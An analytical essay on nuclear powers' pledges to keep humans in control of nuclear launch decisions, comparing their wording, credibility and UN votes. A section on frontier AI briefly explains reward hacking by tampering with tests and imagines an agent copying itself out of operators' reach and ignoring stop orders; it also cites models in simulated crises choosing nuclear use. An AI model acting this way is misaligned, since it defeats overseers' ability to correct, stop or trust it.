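# Nuclear Human-Control Pledges and the Loss of Control of Frontier AI

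## What the nuclear pledges say, and what loss of control of AI means

Since 2022, the nuclear powers have declared, in different words, that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI), will decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Do these declarations add anything to what the states already did, and are they relevant to AI systems that escape the control of the people who build and run them?

A human-control pledge is a state's declaration that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The fullest public list is the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. It covers the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), as well as India and Pakistan. It omits Israel and North Korea, the other two states with nuclear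 weapons. The Association sees a "broad but loose consensus" among the seven, but says they have agreed on no definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and that the major nuclear states are holding no active talks on how to put human control into practice. The pledges made up to mid-2026 concern only nuclear weapons or, at most, weapons in general. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping used broader language about AI at their meetings in September and November 2026.

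### From sensor to leader to weapon

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to weapons. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute surveyed the role of AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States. According to the summary in the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *E-newsletter of the European Network of Independent Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Think Tanks* (2026), she found that China and India have released little official information on their systems, while the United States has published a great deal. Outsiders can therefore describe the American system best.

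In an attack, satellites detect the heat of missile engines soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, a fault in one should not show up in the other. Officers at warning centers compare the readings, judge whether the attack is real and how large it is, and pass that judgment up the chain of command. Senior commanders then join the President on an emergency call and present response options that planners prepared long before, and the President alone decides. Staff use a code to confirm that the order comes from the President, then send a short encrypted message to the forces. Launch crews check the message against their own codes before they fire. A missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between continents, and less from a submarine near the coast, so the President may have only a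 few minutes to decide.

A leader who intends to strike first starts partway through this chain, because there is no incoming attack to assess. Intelligence about the enemy still informs the decision.

The top of the chain of command differs in other states. Chinese units act on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) describes that command as highly centralized. Russia's doctrine leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to the President, as Moscow repeated in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the periodic meeting where the treaty's members review how it is working.

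AI could be used at almost any stage of this process. Rana Agahi wrote for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in November 2026 that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how staff process and verify the data and how leaders see it. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026), a statement by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network and four other security bodies, lists attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making as the stages where AI could enter.

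In attack warning, a trained model might filter which heat signatures an officer sees. In threat assessment, a model could combine radar tracks, satellite images and intercepted messages into one estimate of what the enemy is doing. During the emergency call, software could rank the options or forecast the casualties of each. After the decision, it might route the launch message around damaged relays. None of these uses has a machine order a launch, but in each the software affects either what the leader knows or what happens to the leader's order. Several of the pledges therefore refer to "informing" and "executing" a decision as well as making it.

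### In the loop and on the loop

The usual terms for a human's role in such a system come from the US Department of Defense, which adopted them in 2012 for weapons that can select targets. The Arms Control Association quotes a definition in which a human is in the loop when the weapon requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets." A human on the loop supervises and can stop an automated action, but the machine can choose and attack a target without that person. In a fully automated system, no human has either role.

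If the operator does nothing, a weapon with the operator in the loop will not fire, but one with the operator on the loop will. For example, a ship's defensive gun has a sailor on the loop if it shoots at incoming missiles unless the sailor stops it. This design makes sense because a missile may arrive before anyone could approve the shot. An officer would also be on the loop in a nuclear system that retaliated automatically after detecting an attack unless the officer cancelled the launch within ten minutes.

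Both terms describe a single step, but a nuclear launch has many. A state could keep a human in the loop for the order to fire while unsupervised software discards most sensor alerts before any officer sees them. A state's claim to keep "a human in the loop" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which steps it covers, and the texts differ on which steps those are.

### The wording from 2021 to mid-2026

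The wording below for China and India comes from the governments' own publications. India (2026) delivered its statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating forum in Geneva. The wording for Joe Biden and Xi's meeting in Lima comes from the White House statement, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported it for Reuters in *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024) quotes an American rule from the same autumn. Russia's sentence has two English versions, one from the Arms Control Association and one in *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the Russian report. The remaining wording comes from the Association's fact sheet.

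| Date | Who, and where | Words | Wording from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body, in a recommendation | "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" | Arms Control Association |
| June 2022 | Britain, in its defense AI strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Arms Control Association |
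| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a joint paper for the NPT Review Conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Arms Control Association |
| October 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | "a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's choices to start or end nuclear use | Arms Control Association |
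| September 2024 | States endorsing the Blueprint for Action of the Seoul summit on military AI | "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement," for the same actions as in August 2022 | Arms Control Association |
| October 2024 | United States, in a framework for its national security agencies | agencies may not use AI to remove "a human 'in the loop'" for the actions named in October 2022 | Liang |
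| November 16, 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Renshaw and Hunnicutt |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defense act for fiscal 2025 | AI is not to weaken "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Arms Control Association |
| November 27, 2025 | China, in its white paper on arms control | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | China's State Council Information Office |
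| February 24, 2026 | India, at the Conference on Disarmament | "the decision to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" | India |
| Before April 27, 2026 | Russia, in its report to the NPT Review Conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | *Messages from Moscow* |
| By April 30, 2026 | United States, in its report to the same conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Arms Control Association |

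The first entry is the commission's non-binding advice that key states affirm the principle as their policy, and that Washington discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with Russia and with China separately. Britain was the first government on the list to make its own statement. It promised political control "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems," which assumes that AI might be used in the nuclear force.

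The joint paper of August 2022 covers the largest part of the launch chain. It applies to actions that inform a decision and actions that carry it out, but only if they are "critical," which the three governments did not define. It would cover a model that filters radar alerts if the alerts were critical to what the President or prime minister learned. The Seoul blueprint repeats this wording almost exactly, and its endorsers include Pakistan, which is not a party to the NPT. In its reply to a General Assembly resolution, Pakistan also supported the principle of "meaningful human control" over decisions on nuclear use and urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. Russia, replying to the same resolution, opposed putting that phrase into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

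The American framework of October 2024 applies to the government's own agencies. For uses it calls high-impact, an agency must follow minimum risk practices or seek an annual waiver. The nuclear rule belongs to a separate class of prohibited uses, for which Liang reports that no waiver is available.

The statement Biden and Xi made in Lima is narrower. It covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons" and leaves out what happens before and after. On a plain reading it would not cover the radar filter, although one can argue that a leader who sees only what a machine lets through does not fully control the decision. China had previously declined to join such a statement. In NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), NPR's Asma Khalid reported from Lima that this was the first time China had made one, and that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it an important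 first step toward handling a long-term strategic risk.

A month later, Congress addressed a different stage of the chain. The passage of section 1638 that the Arms Control Association quotes protects human action in carrying out the President's decisions, but it does not mention the information that leads up to those decisions. Each taken alone, the Lima pledge covers the decision, in the middle of the chain, and section 1638 covers its execution, at the end.

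Readers often cite the 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office as a nuclear pledge, and it may well be one. But the sentence they cite is in the section on military uses of AI and covers "all relevant weapons systems." The passage on nuclear command refers to strict laws and reliable technical means that prevent unauthorized or accidental launches, and does not mention AI. Nuclear missiles are presumably "relevant weapons systems," but the government does not say so in either passage.

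The scope of India's pledge depends on which text one reads. The Arms Control Association quotes Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri as saying that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control." In the text India published, the pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which humans will take, and does not mention control. India also acknowledges in that passage that AI in nuclear command and control "raises questions," and its wording, "we have clarified," implies that it regarded the point as already made. Ballawar (2026), in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, compares the statement with resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, which the General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025, and finds a shared conviction that human judgment must stay at the core of nuclear decisions. Russia and the other nuclear weapon states opposed the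 resolution that Mexico sponsored on this topic that autumn.

The passage that commentators quote from Russia's report does not name AI. It says that the Russian approach remains constant despite "technological progress." The commentator in *Messages from Moscow* still takes the line to be about AI, and welcomes it as the first of its kind from Moscow that they know of. In the Association's unofficial translation, human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role," which suggests that humans share in deciding the outcome. In the other English version, Russia ensures "decisive human involvement." Both versions describe the human role as involvement and judgment, and use the word "control" only where Russia describes strict oversight or control by its highest military and political leaders.

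The Association dates the latest US report to May 2026, which is slightly late. United States (2026), a statement that Assistant Secretary Christopher Yeaw delivered to the conference on May 1, describes the report as "recently released" and mentions an event held on it the day before. The Trump administration added "in all cases" to the 2022 wording and dropped the phrase about "all actions critical to" informing and executing. Whether the change was deliberate is unclear. The older wording called for a human in every critical action, while the newer one could be satisfied by a human taking part at some point in the informing and at some point in the executing.

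Only the American texts in the table use the phrase "human in the loop", though it has become the common label for all of these statements. The others refer to control, involvement, judgment or responsibility, and it isn't clear from any of these terms alone what happens if the human does nothing.

### Frontier AI, misaligned systems and loss of control

The AI in these texts is a component that an armed force chooses to install. Frontier AI, by contrast, means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the agents built on them. A model is no longer frontier AI once better ones appear. One general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a trip, whereas a launch detector has one task and a specification that engineers can test it against. An agent is a model running inside software that lets it execute commands, open web pages and send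 messages over many steps. The vocabulary of the loop applies fairly well to agents. A programmer who approves each of an agent's commands is in the loop, and one who lets it run while watching the screen is on the loop.

Developers train a modern AI model by scoring the outputs of a very large network of adjustable numbers. They then change the numbers to make high-scoring outputs more likely, rather than writing rules for the model's behavior. The score is an imperfect substitute for what they want. If they reward a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests, training may favor better programs or tampering with the tests, since both raise the score. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. A system can have an aim in this sense without feelings or awareness, as long as its actions keep tending toward some result when circumstances change or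 something stands in the way.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the expert panel he chairs, uses "loss of control" for a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. If an agent escapes its test environment and its operators find it and shut it down an hour later, the incident is serious but does not meet this definition, because the operators had a clear way to regain control. A model that thieves have copied and run for their own purposes does not meet it either, because the thieves control it.

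Misalignment is a property of an AI system, whereas loss of control also depends on whether anyone can stop the system. Either can occur without the other. Laboratory staff may keep control of a misaligned model if they watch its every action and can switch it off. A system with no hidden aim could in principle spread until no one could stop it, as some computer worms have, because someone released it carelessly.

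Misuse and malfunction also differ from loss of control. All three could happen to a general-purpose agent that maintains the computers of an early-warning network. If an intruder tells the agent to plant false alerts and it complies, that is misuse. A person is steering a working system toward harm, and the remedy is to catch that person or cut off their access. If a software fault makes the agent delete half of the day's sensor records, that is a malfunction. The system failed to do what its makers specified, the failure tends toward no particular result, and engineers can take the agent offline and repair it. Loss of control would require the agent to copy itself to machines that the operators cannot find and to keep altering the network after they have ordered it to stop, with no person directing it and no known means of stopping it.

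Real cases can fall into more than one of these categories. If an intruder releases an agent and then cannot stop it, misuse has led to loss of control. A malfunction could disable the off switch that operators were relying on. The cause may also be hard to determine from outside, since a deleted record looks the same whether the system deleted it because of a fault or in pursuit of an unintended aim.

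The nuclear pledges most plainly rule out delegation, a deliberate choice by people to let a machine make a decision. A government that gave software the authority to launch would break its pledge even if the software worked as designed. That alone would not mean the government had lost control in the panel's sense, as long as officers could switch the software off. Conversely, a frontier model might spread beyond its developer's reach without any state having delegated a decision to it. On their face, most of the sentences in the table would not apply to that case unless the model got into the launch chain. China's 2025 phrase comes closest to an exception, because it asks for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" and so concerns what a system might do without permission. But it covers only weapons, and China did not specify whether it meant unauthorized actions by people or by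 machines.

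## Whether the pledges cost the states anything

A state that pledges not to delegate a nuclear launch to software gives something up only if it might otherwise have done so, and many analysts doubt that any state would. Even if a pledge rules out nothing a state would have done, a rival may learn something from it about the state's plans, or it may give both sides a shared definition to use afterward. Two neighbors who agree that "the boundary" means the near bank of the stream can use that definition in their next quarrel, even if neither ever planned to build across it.

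### What a costless promise can do

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's survey "Cheap Talk" (1996) describes two properties that give a listener reason to believe such a statement. A statement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to do what they announced. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'll keep to the right," called to an oncoming cyclist on a narrow path, has both properties because a lie would hurt the speaker too.

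Farrell and Rabin contrast such cases with an old story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch rabbits alone. Each does best if both hunt the stag, so "I'll hunt the stag" is self-committing. In the game theorist Robert Aumann's version, a hunter chasing rabbits catches more if his partner is away waiting for the stag. A hunter who is too nervous to rely on his partner and plans to chase rabbits would therefore make the same promise as an honest one, so his partner learns nothing from it.

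Nuclear pledges look more like the stag hunt than the cyclists. A government that intends to keep people in charge of launches wants its rivals to know, because a rival that fears a machine might launch too readily may strike sooner. But a government that is secretly automating its retaliation may also want its rivals to believe that people are in charge.

In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a leader can make a commitment credible. A leader can sink costs by taking an expensive step that only a serious state would take, such as moving troops to a border. Or a leader can tie their own hands, so that they bear a cost only if they break their word, as when voters punish a president who backs down from a public threat. A human-control pledge involves no sunk cost, and it ties a leader's hands only to the extent that others could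 detect a breach. Software in a command bunker is about as hard to see from outside as anything a state owns. Domestic law constrains leaders a little more. An American president who wanted automatic retaliation would have to get around section 1638, the policy Congress set in 2024, and many officers and contractors would know about it.

None of this affects the value of a shared notion, which Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two could not agree beforehand. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, which each person picks because they expect the other to expect it. He thought limits in war worked similarly. Enemies who cannot negotiate can still both keep to "no gas", whereas "some gas"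 would require them to settle how much, where and against whom.

A pledge can work as a focal point even if states give up nothing by making it, just as people in Schelling's example give up nothing by meeting at Grand Central. "Humans decide on nuclear use" has some of the simplicity of "no gas." The 2022 formula of the United States, Britain and France does not, since two governments could argue for years about which actions are "critical." By Schelling's standard, the sentence that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima is the better focal point, although it covers less of the launch chain.

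### The case that the pledges are empty

Skeptics rarely set the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. No nuclear-armed state meant to let AI order a launch.
2. A promise not to do what one would never do excludes nothing.
3. A promise that nobody can verify informs nobody.
4. So the pledges are empty.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the argument covers exclusion and information but leaves out shared notions. A skeptic could repair it by adding that the states attach no common meaning to their words. This has some support, since the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and Russia has made the same complaint at the United Nations. But a focal point can start out vague and become sharper as people use it, so the lack of definitions shows only that the states have not yet built a shared notion.

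*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, vigorously defends the premise about intentions. It argues that Biden and Xi could easily agree because "it is something they would never have considered anyway." Political leaders are confident in their own judgment and won't hand over the most important decision of their lives. Elected leaders would also face a public that distrusts AI. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and the whole command system exists to keep it that way. The commentary also points to two technical obstacles: nobody knows how to make an AI system that an enemy cannot fool with doctored inputs, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train one on.

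The commentator also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, but weaker than the large number makes it seem, because a military that wanted an AI system for nuclear decisions would be unlikely to advertise for it in published tenders.

### Perimeter

The nearest thing to a counterexample is Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, from Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who wrote about it publicly in 1993, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009). On their accounts, the leadership would switch the system on in a crisis. Seismic, light and radiation sensors would then register nuclear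 explosions on Soviet soil, while other equipment checked whether the links to the General Staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links were down, authority to launch would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The Soviet Union tested the rocket system in 1984 and put it on duty soon afterward. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a Russian newspaper that it was still in service. There is much less evidence for the legend of a fully automatic "dead hand". According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version with no humans in it but rejected it. Some former officials have described more automatic arrangements, but their accounts conflict. Outsiders don't know how the system works today or whether engineers have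 added modern AI to it.

This history gives the skeptics some support. The Soviet Union had as strong a motive to automate as any state has had, since it feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, and it still left the last step to people. But the same history also weakens the commentator's argument about the pride of leaders. Perimeter took no decision away from a living leader, because it dealt with the case in which the leader was dead and somebody or something else had to act. A ruler who trusts no subordinate might even prefer to leave that decision to a machine rather than an officer.

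On a plain reading, Perimeter satisfies the Lima sentence, because nothing would launch without the duty officers. But the officers would have acted almost entirely on what the sensors reported, and under the 2022 formula of the three Western powers, somebody would have to explain how humans controlled that step. Whether a pledge excludes any real system therefore depends a good deal on its wording, and the broader wording excludes more.

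### Shorter warning times

The premise about intentions describes current governments, but the pledges have no expiry date, and the pressure to automate may grow. The commentator in AI Frontiers points out that a leader has traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that maneuvering hypersonic weapons, which get closer before sensors detect them, could cut this to less than 10 minutes. The commentator worries that people will decide badly in so little time, but the short time also gives a future leader a reason to let a faster system decide.

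In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called for an American "dead hand" in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*. They argued that shrinking attack times might leave a president unable to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system, based on AI, that would carry out responses chosen in advance. Senior officers did not take up the idea. Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI center, said soon afterward that nuclear command was the one area where he would hesitate to use AI. *Chapter 2. Nuclear Weapons*, a survey by the Russian think tank PIR Center, presents AI in nuclear command as a stabilizing force because it strengthens deterrence by "making nuclear retaliation inevitable." This argument doesn't require removing humans from the decision, but it shows why an analyst might welcome automation as a safeguard while the drafters of the pledges treat it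 as a danger.

A state with little warning of an attack can wait rather than delegate if its submarines would survive a first strike. Most of the pressure to delegate falls on states that doubt their forces would survive. So the chance that some nuclear-armed state will be tempted to delegate in the coming decades seems small but well above zero. A public promise would help a little against that temptation, mostly by giving government officials something to cite when they object. The claim that the pledges exclude nothing is therefore too strong. Even a small reduction in the chance of nuclear war is worth having, though nobody can say how much the promise lowers it.

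### What a rival can learn from a promise it can't check

The remaining premise, that an unverifiable promise informs nobody, confuses proof with evidence. A listener learns something from a statement whenever one kind of speaker is more likely to make it than another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American analyst puts the chance that a rival is planning automatic launch at 10 percent. Suppose also that a rival with no such plan would sign a pledge 95 percent of the time and one with such a plan would sign 60 percent of the time. Once the rival has signed, the chance is

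0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.066,

or a little under 7 percent. If both kinds of rival would sign equally often, it stays at 10 percent.

How much the pledges reveal about launch systems depends on whether a state that plans to automate would find it harder to sign. It would if it wanted the system to frighten others, since adversaries must know about a system to be deterred by it. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Trump, which would have been pointless if he wanted everyone to think that humans controlled Russia's retaliation. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter, the system known as the "dead hand", secret for years. Yarynich explained that it existed to calm Soviet leaders, who would not have to launch on an uncertain warning if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. A state with that motive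 could sign without difficulty, so the pledges are probably weak evidence about launch systems.

### China's refusal and change of position

China held out at first, which suggests that it saw some disadvantage in signing. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that the White House had disclosed China's refusal to commit to human decisions on nuclear use before the Seoul summit on military AI that September. Tarun Chhabra, the director of technology at the National Security Council, had said that summer that all countries should sign up to the American position. Sixty of the 100 countries at Seoul adopted the summit's blueprint, which included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but China did not. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to a sentence on the same subject.

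Beijing may have been keeping the pledge as a bargaining chip. The timing partly fits, since a concession is more valuable at a leaders' meeting than in a working group. But Biden was an outgoing president by then, and China made no visible gain from the statement, though it may have wanted to appear as America's equal in a joint text.

Another explanation is that China dislikes texts drafted by the United States and its allies. The Seoul sentence used the three Western powers' 2022 formula, while at Lima China could negotiate its own wording. However, China had endorsed the closing document of the previous summit in the series, at The Hague in 2023, so it did not object to the forum itself. That document did not include a similar sentence about nuclear weapons.

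China may also have feared demands for transparency. A promise about every action "critical to informing" a decision would raise more questions than a promise about the decision alone, such as which actions count and where the software sits. China's later conduct supports this reading. In October 2025, according to an automatic transcript of the UN's *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), China objected to a Japanese draft on disarmament that it thought would turn transparency measures into uniform standards. It wanted such measures to remain voluntary and to suit each country's conditions. The draft did not concern AI, but the same objection would apply to a pledge that led to questions about command systems.

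A further reason, according to experts consulted by GZERO Media, was that China had signaled at the UN that nuclear weapons should never be used in war and that powerful weapons should stay under human control, while avoiding direct official statements on AI and nuclear launch. A government that presses others to renounce first use may see little point in a pledge about who gives the launch order.

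Dislike of the drafting and fear of transparency explain more than the bargaining chip does, because they account for both China's refusal and its acceptance of a narrower text. On either explanation, China objected to the text around the sentence and the questions the sentence might lead to. Its change of position is therefore poor evidence that Beijing gave up an option to automate launches. But it does show that at least one government saw drawbacks to making a statement on this subject, and others can learn from a statement only if making it has drawbacks. Washington learned mainly that China would agree to a narrow sentence in a bilateral text.

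In an October 2025 commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani stressed that both countries were exploring AI in the parts of nuclear command that the Lima text leaves out, and that neither was saying much about it. They thought it unrealistic to expect the two countries to agree on limits there.

### What the nuclear states refused at the United Nations

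That autumn Mexico asked the UN General Assembly to affirm human control over nuclear weapons, as most nuclear powers had already done. The Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which became resolution 80/23, demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate the weapons. It noted the Lima statement and the British and French commitment with approval. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states that had not yet done so to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to tell relevant forums about them voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

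Mexico had softened the draft during consultations that began in July, and its delegate told the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the resolution would create no new process and cost no money. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8 and the Assembly by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions each time, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). A UN press release lists the nine votes against in the Assembly as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted for it. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) found the pattern unsurprising but still saw the resolution as a platform for further talks.

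In its *Explanation of vote* (2025), France objected on behalf of all three Western governments that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and in the next sentence repeated their 2022 commitment to human control. Japan abstained for a similar reason, and Australia and Switzerland voted in favor but wished the text had included more on how AI might reduce nuclear risks. Still, this is an odd reason for the three governments to reject a demand they claim to meet already.

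Russia gave a fuller reason. Its delegate told the committee that the initiative was premature because states had no shared understanding of AI or of human control, and that without one any commitment would be "speculative in nature" and open to varied interpretations. He also wanted the subject kept within wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among states with nuclear weapons. The following spring, Russia made its own declaration, which defined its terms no more fully than Mexico's text had. Russia evidently objected less to vagueness than to other states choosing the words and separating AI from the rest of the nuclear balance.

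A vote against a UN text is weak evidence of a state's motives, because nuclear powers fairly routinely vote against disarmament resolutions from non-nuclear states. The committee also approved a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, and only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Britain and France did not. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024, and Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the switch to the Trump administration's pursuit of dominance in AI. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, quote the American view that settling the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty." Hostility to AI governance at the UN therefore explains much of the American vote on the nuclear text, but not the British and French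 votes, which more likely reflect an objection to something in the text itself.

That text goes beyond what Britain and France had promised in three ways. It covers whole command systems, where they had spoken of critical actions. It asks states to put the principle into operation and publish the result. Its fourth paragraph also places the subject on the Assembly's provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. Neither government named any of these as its reason, so it is only an inference that they mattered. But if human control is settled policy, a state gives up little by endorsing the principle and more by showing how it carries it out. After the vote, according to the UN transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition to win over the nuclear states, which had still "elected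 to turn their back."

### The sentence that disappeared, and the one that survived

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a list of non-binding principles that included the 2022 wording on human control of nuclear decisions. The United States removed that sentence from the version that other governments formally endorsed that November.

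The November text gives no reason for dropping the sentence. The obvious guess is that almost all the governments Washington hoped to recruit had no nuclear weapons, so the sentence would not have constrained them and was better suited to a forum of nuclear powers. But dozens of such governments accepted nearly the same sentence at Seoul ten months later, so they can't have found it very hard to accept. Washington may also have wanted a text that China could one day join. A retreat from the principle is the least likely explanation, because the Biden administration later repeated it at Seoul and forbade its own agencies to breach it. The sentence was no burden to the United States on its own, but it apparently became a nuisance in a document that many states had to sign.

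The Trump administration did not rescind the declaration, but Mennesson and Harjani found that its principles were getting little attention by late 2025. Trump had also decided to skip the Nuclear Posture Review, the kind of document in which the Biden administration had promised to keep a human in the loop. At the next military AI summit after Seoul, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, citing the Beijing Daily. That spring, the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human in the loop in its report to the NPT Review Conference.

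The pledge had now survived a change of president, in a government that was discarding much of its predecessor's work on AI. An administration so wary of commitments may have kept only those that bound it to nothing. But a pledge can serve as a focal point without binding anyone, as long as it remains what the other side expects.

### If the worry itself is misplaced

The commentator in AI Frontiers thinks researchers and governments have spent too much time on machines that launch missiles. One recent example is a King's College London study in which language models playing state leaders in simulated crises turned to nuclear weapons 95 percent of the time. The commentator accepts the finding but thinks it doesn't matter, because no government would give a model that role. The real danger, in the commentator's view, is that AI will make humans more likely to start a nuclear war. An AI arms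 race could make each side feel less secure. Deepfakes, deception and faulty analysis could mislead leaders, some of whom have already reacted publicly to AI-generated images. Faster weapons could also leave leaders less time to think.

This is a reasonable ranking of the dangers, and one can hold it while thinking the pledges worth having, but it calls their scope into question. None of them addresses an arms race or faster missiles. Only the wording about "informing" a decision, which the Lima statement lacks, is relevant to the danger of a leader being misled by bad information. If the commentator is right, the states have found it easiest to agree on the step where AI was least likely to do harm.

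## Human control: what it asks of a launch decision and of an AI system

Designers of nuclear command systems had defined what it means to control a weapon long before any government promised to keep AI away from the launch order. Their definition has two parts that are in tension, and neither settles whether a human or a machine gives the order.

### Always and never

A nuclear state wants its weapons always to work when its leaders order their use, even after a devastating attack. If a rival thinks a clever first strike could disable the arsenal, it may strike early in a crisis. The state also wants no weapon ever to go off by accident or without authority. Peter Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to a US Senate committee, called the conflict between these aims the "always/never dilemma." Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*,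 ties the first aim to positive control, the assurance that a weapon works when properly ordered, and the second to negative control, the assurance that it never works otherwise.

Negative control consists largely of obstacles. American warheads contain sensors that block detonation unless the warhead has gone through the spin and altitude changes of an intended flight, so dropping one will not set it off. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, though Narang notes that it can only delay a determined user. Positive control depends on robust communications and well-trained crews. The two aims conflict most sharply when a unit loses contact with its leaders, because a force built for negative control then does nothing ("fails safe"), while one built for positive control can still fire ("fails deadly").

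States also change the balance over time. Narang argues that all of them eventually give the people holding the weapons the ability to use them, but at different times. British submarines carry everything their crews need to launch, even in peacetime. He thinks Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a war with India, for fear that India would cut its communications. China would probably wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear strike. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that states that let lower-level commanders use weapons early in a crisis risk unintended escalation. A rival can therefore learn little from a peacetime pledge about who, or what, will be able to launch a few days into a war.

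The terms "positive control" and "negative control" can mislead, and Arceneaux (2015) points out in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* that writers have used them in several senses. For example, Section 1638, the rule Congress passed in 2024, protects "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions, but requiring a person to act before anything launches is an obstacle to launch, and so belongs to negative control.

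Human control is a separate requirement from weapons always working when properly ordered and never working otherwise. A state could meet both of those requirements by making software its lawful launch authority, if the software fired whenever the state's doctrine called for it and never otherwise, but no human would have made the decision. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a chapter on nuclear and cyber weapons, describe a third requirement that is closer to human control, which is that civilian leaders hold the authority. It still differs from what Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, because a colonel who launched on his own judgment would violate civilian control even though a human had made the decision. Britain's promise of "human political control" rules out such a launch, but the Lima sentence does not.

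### What happens before the decision

The 2022 wording of the United States, Britain and France covers the critical actions that inform a decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. The Lima sentence therefore leaves out at least four tasks that a person or machine has to do before a leader decides: warn that an attack is under way, work out who launched it, draw up possible responses and estimate how long the leader has to choose.

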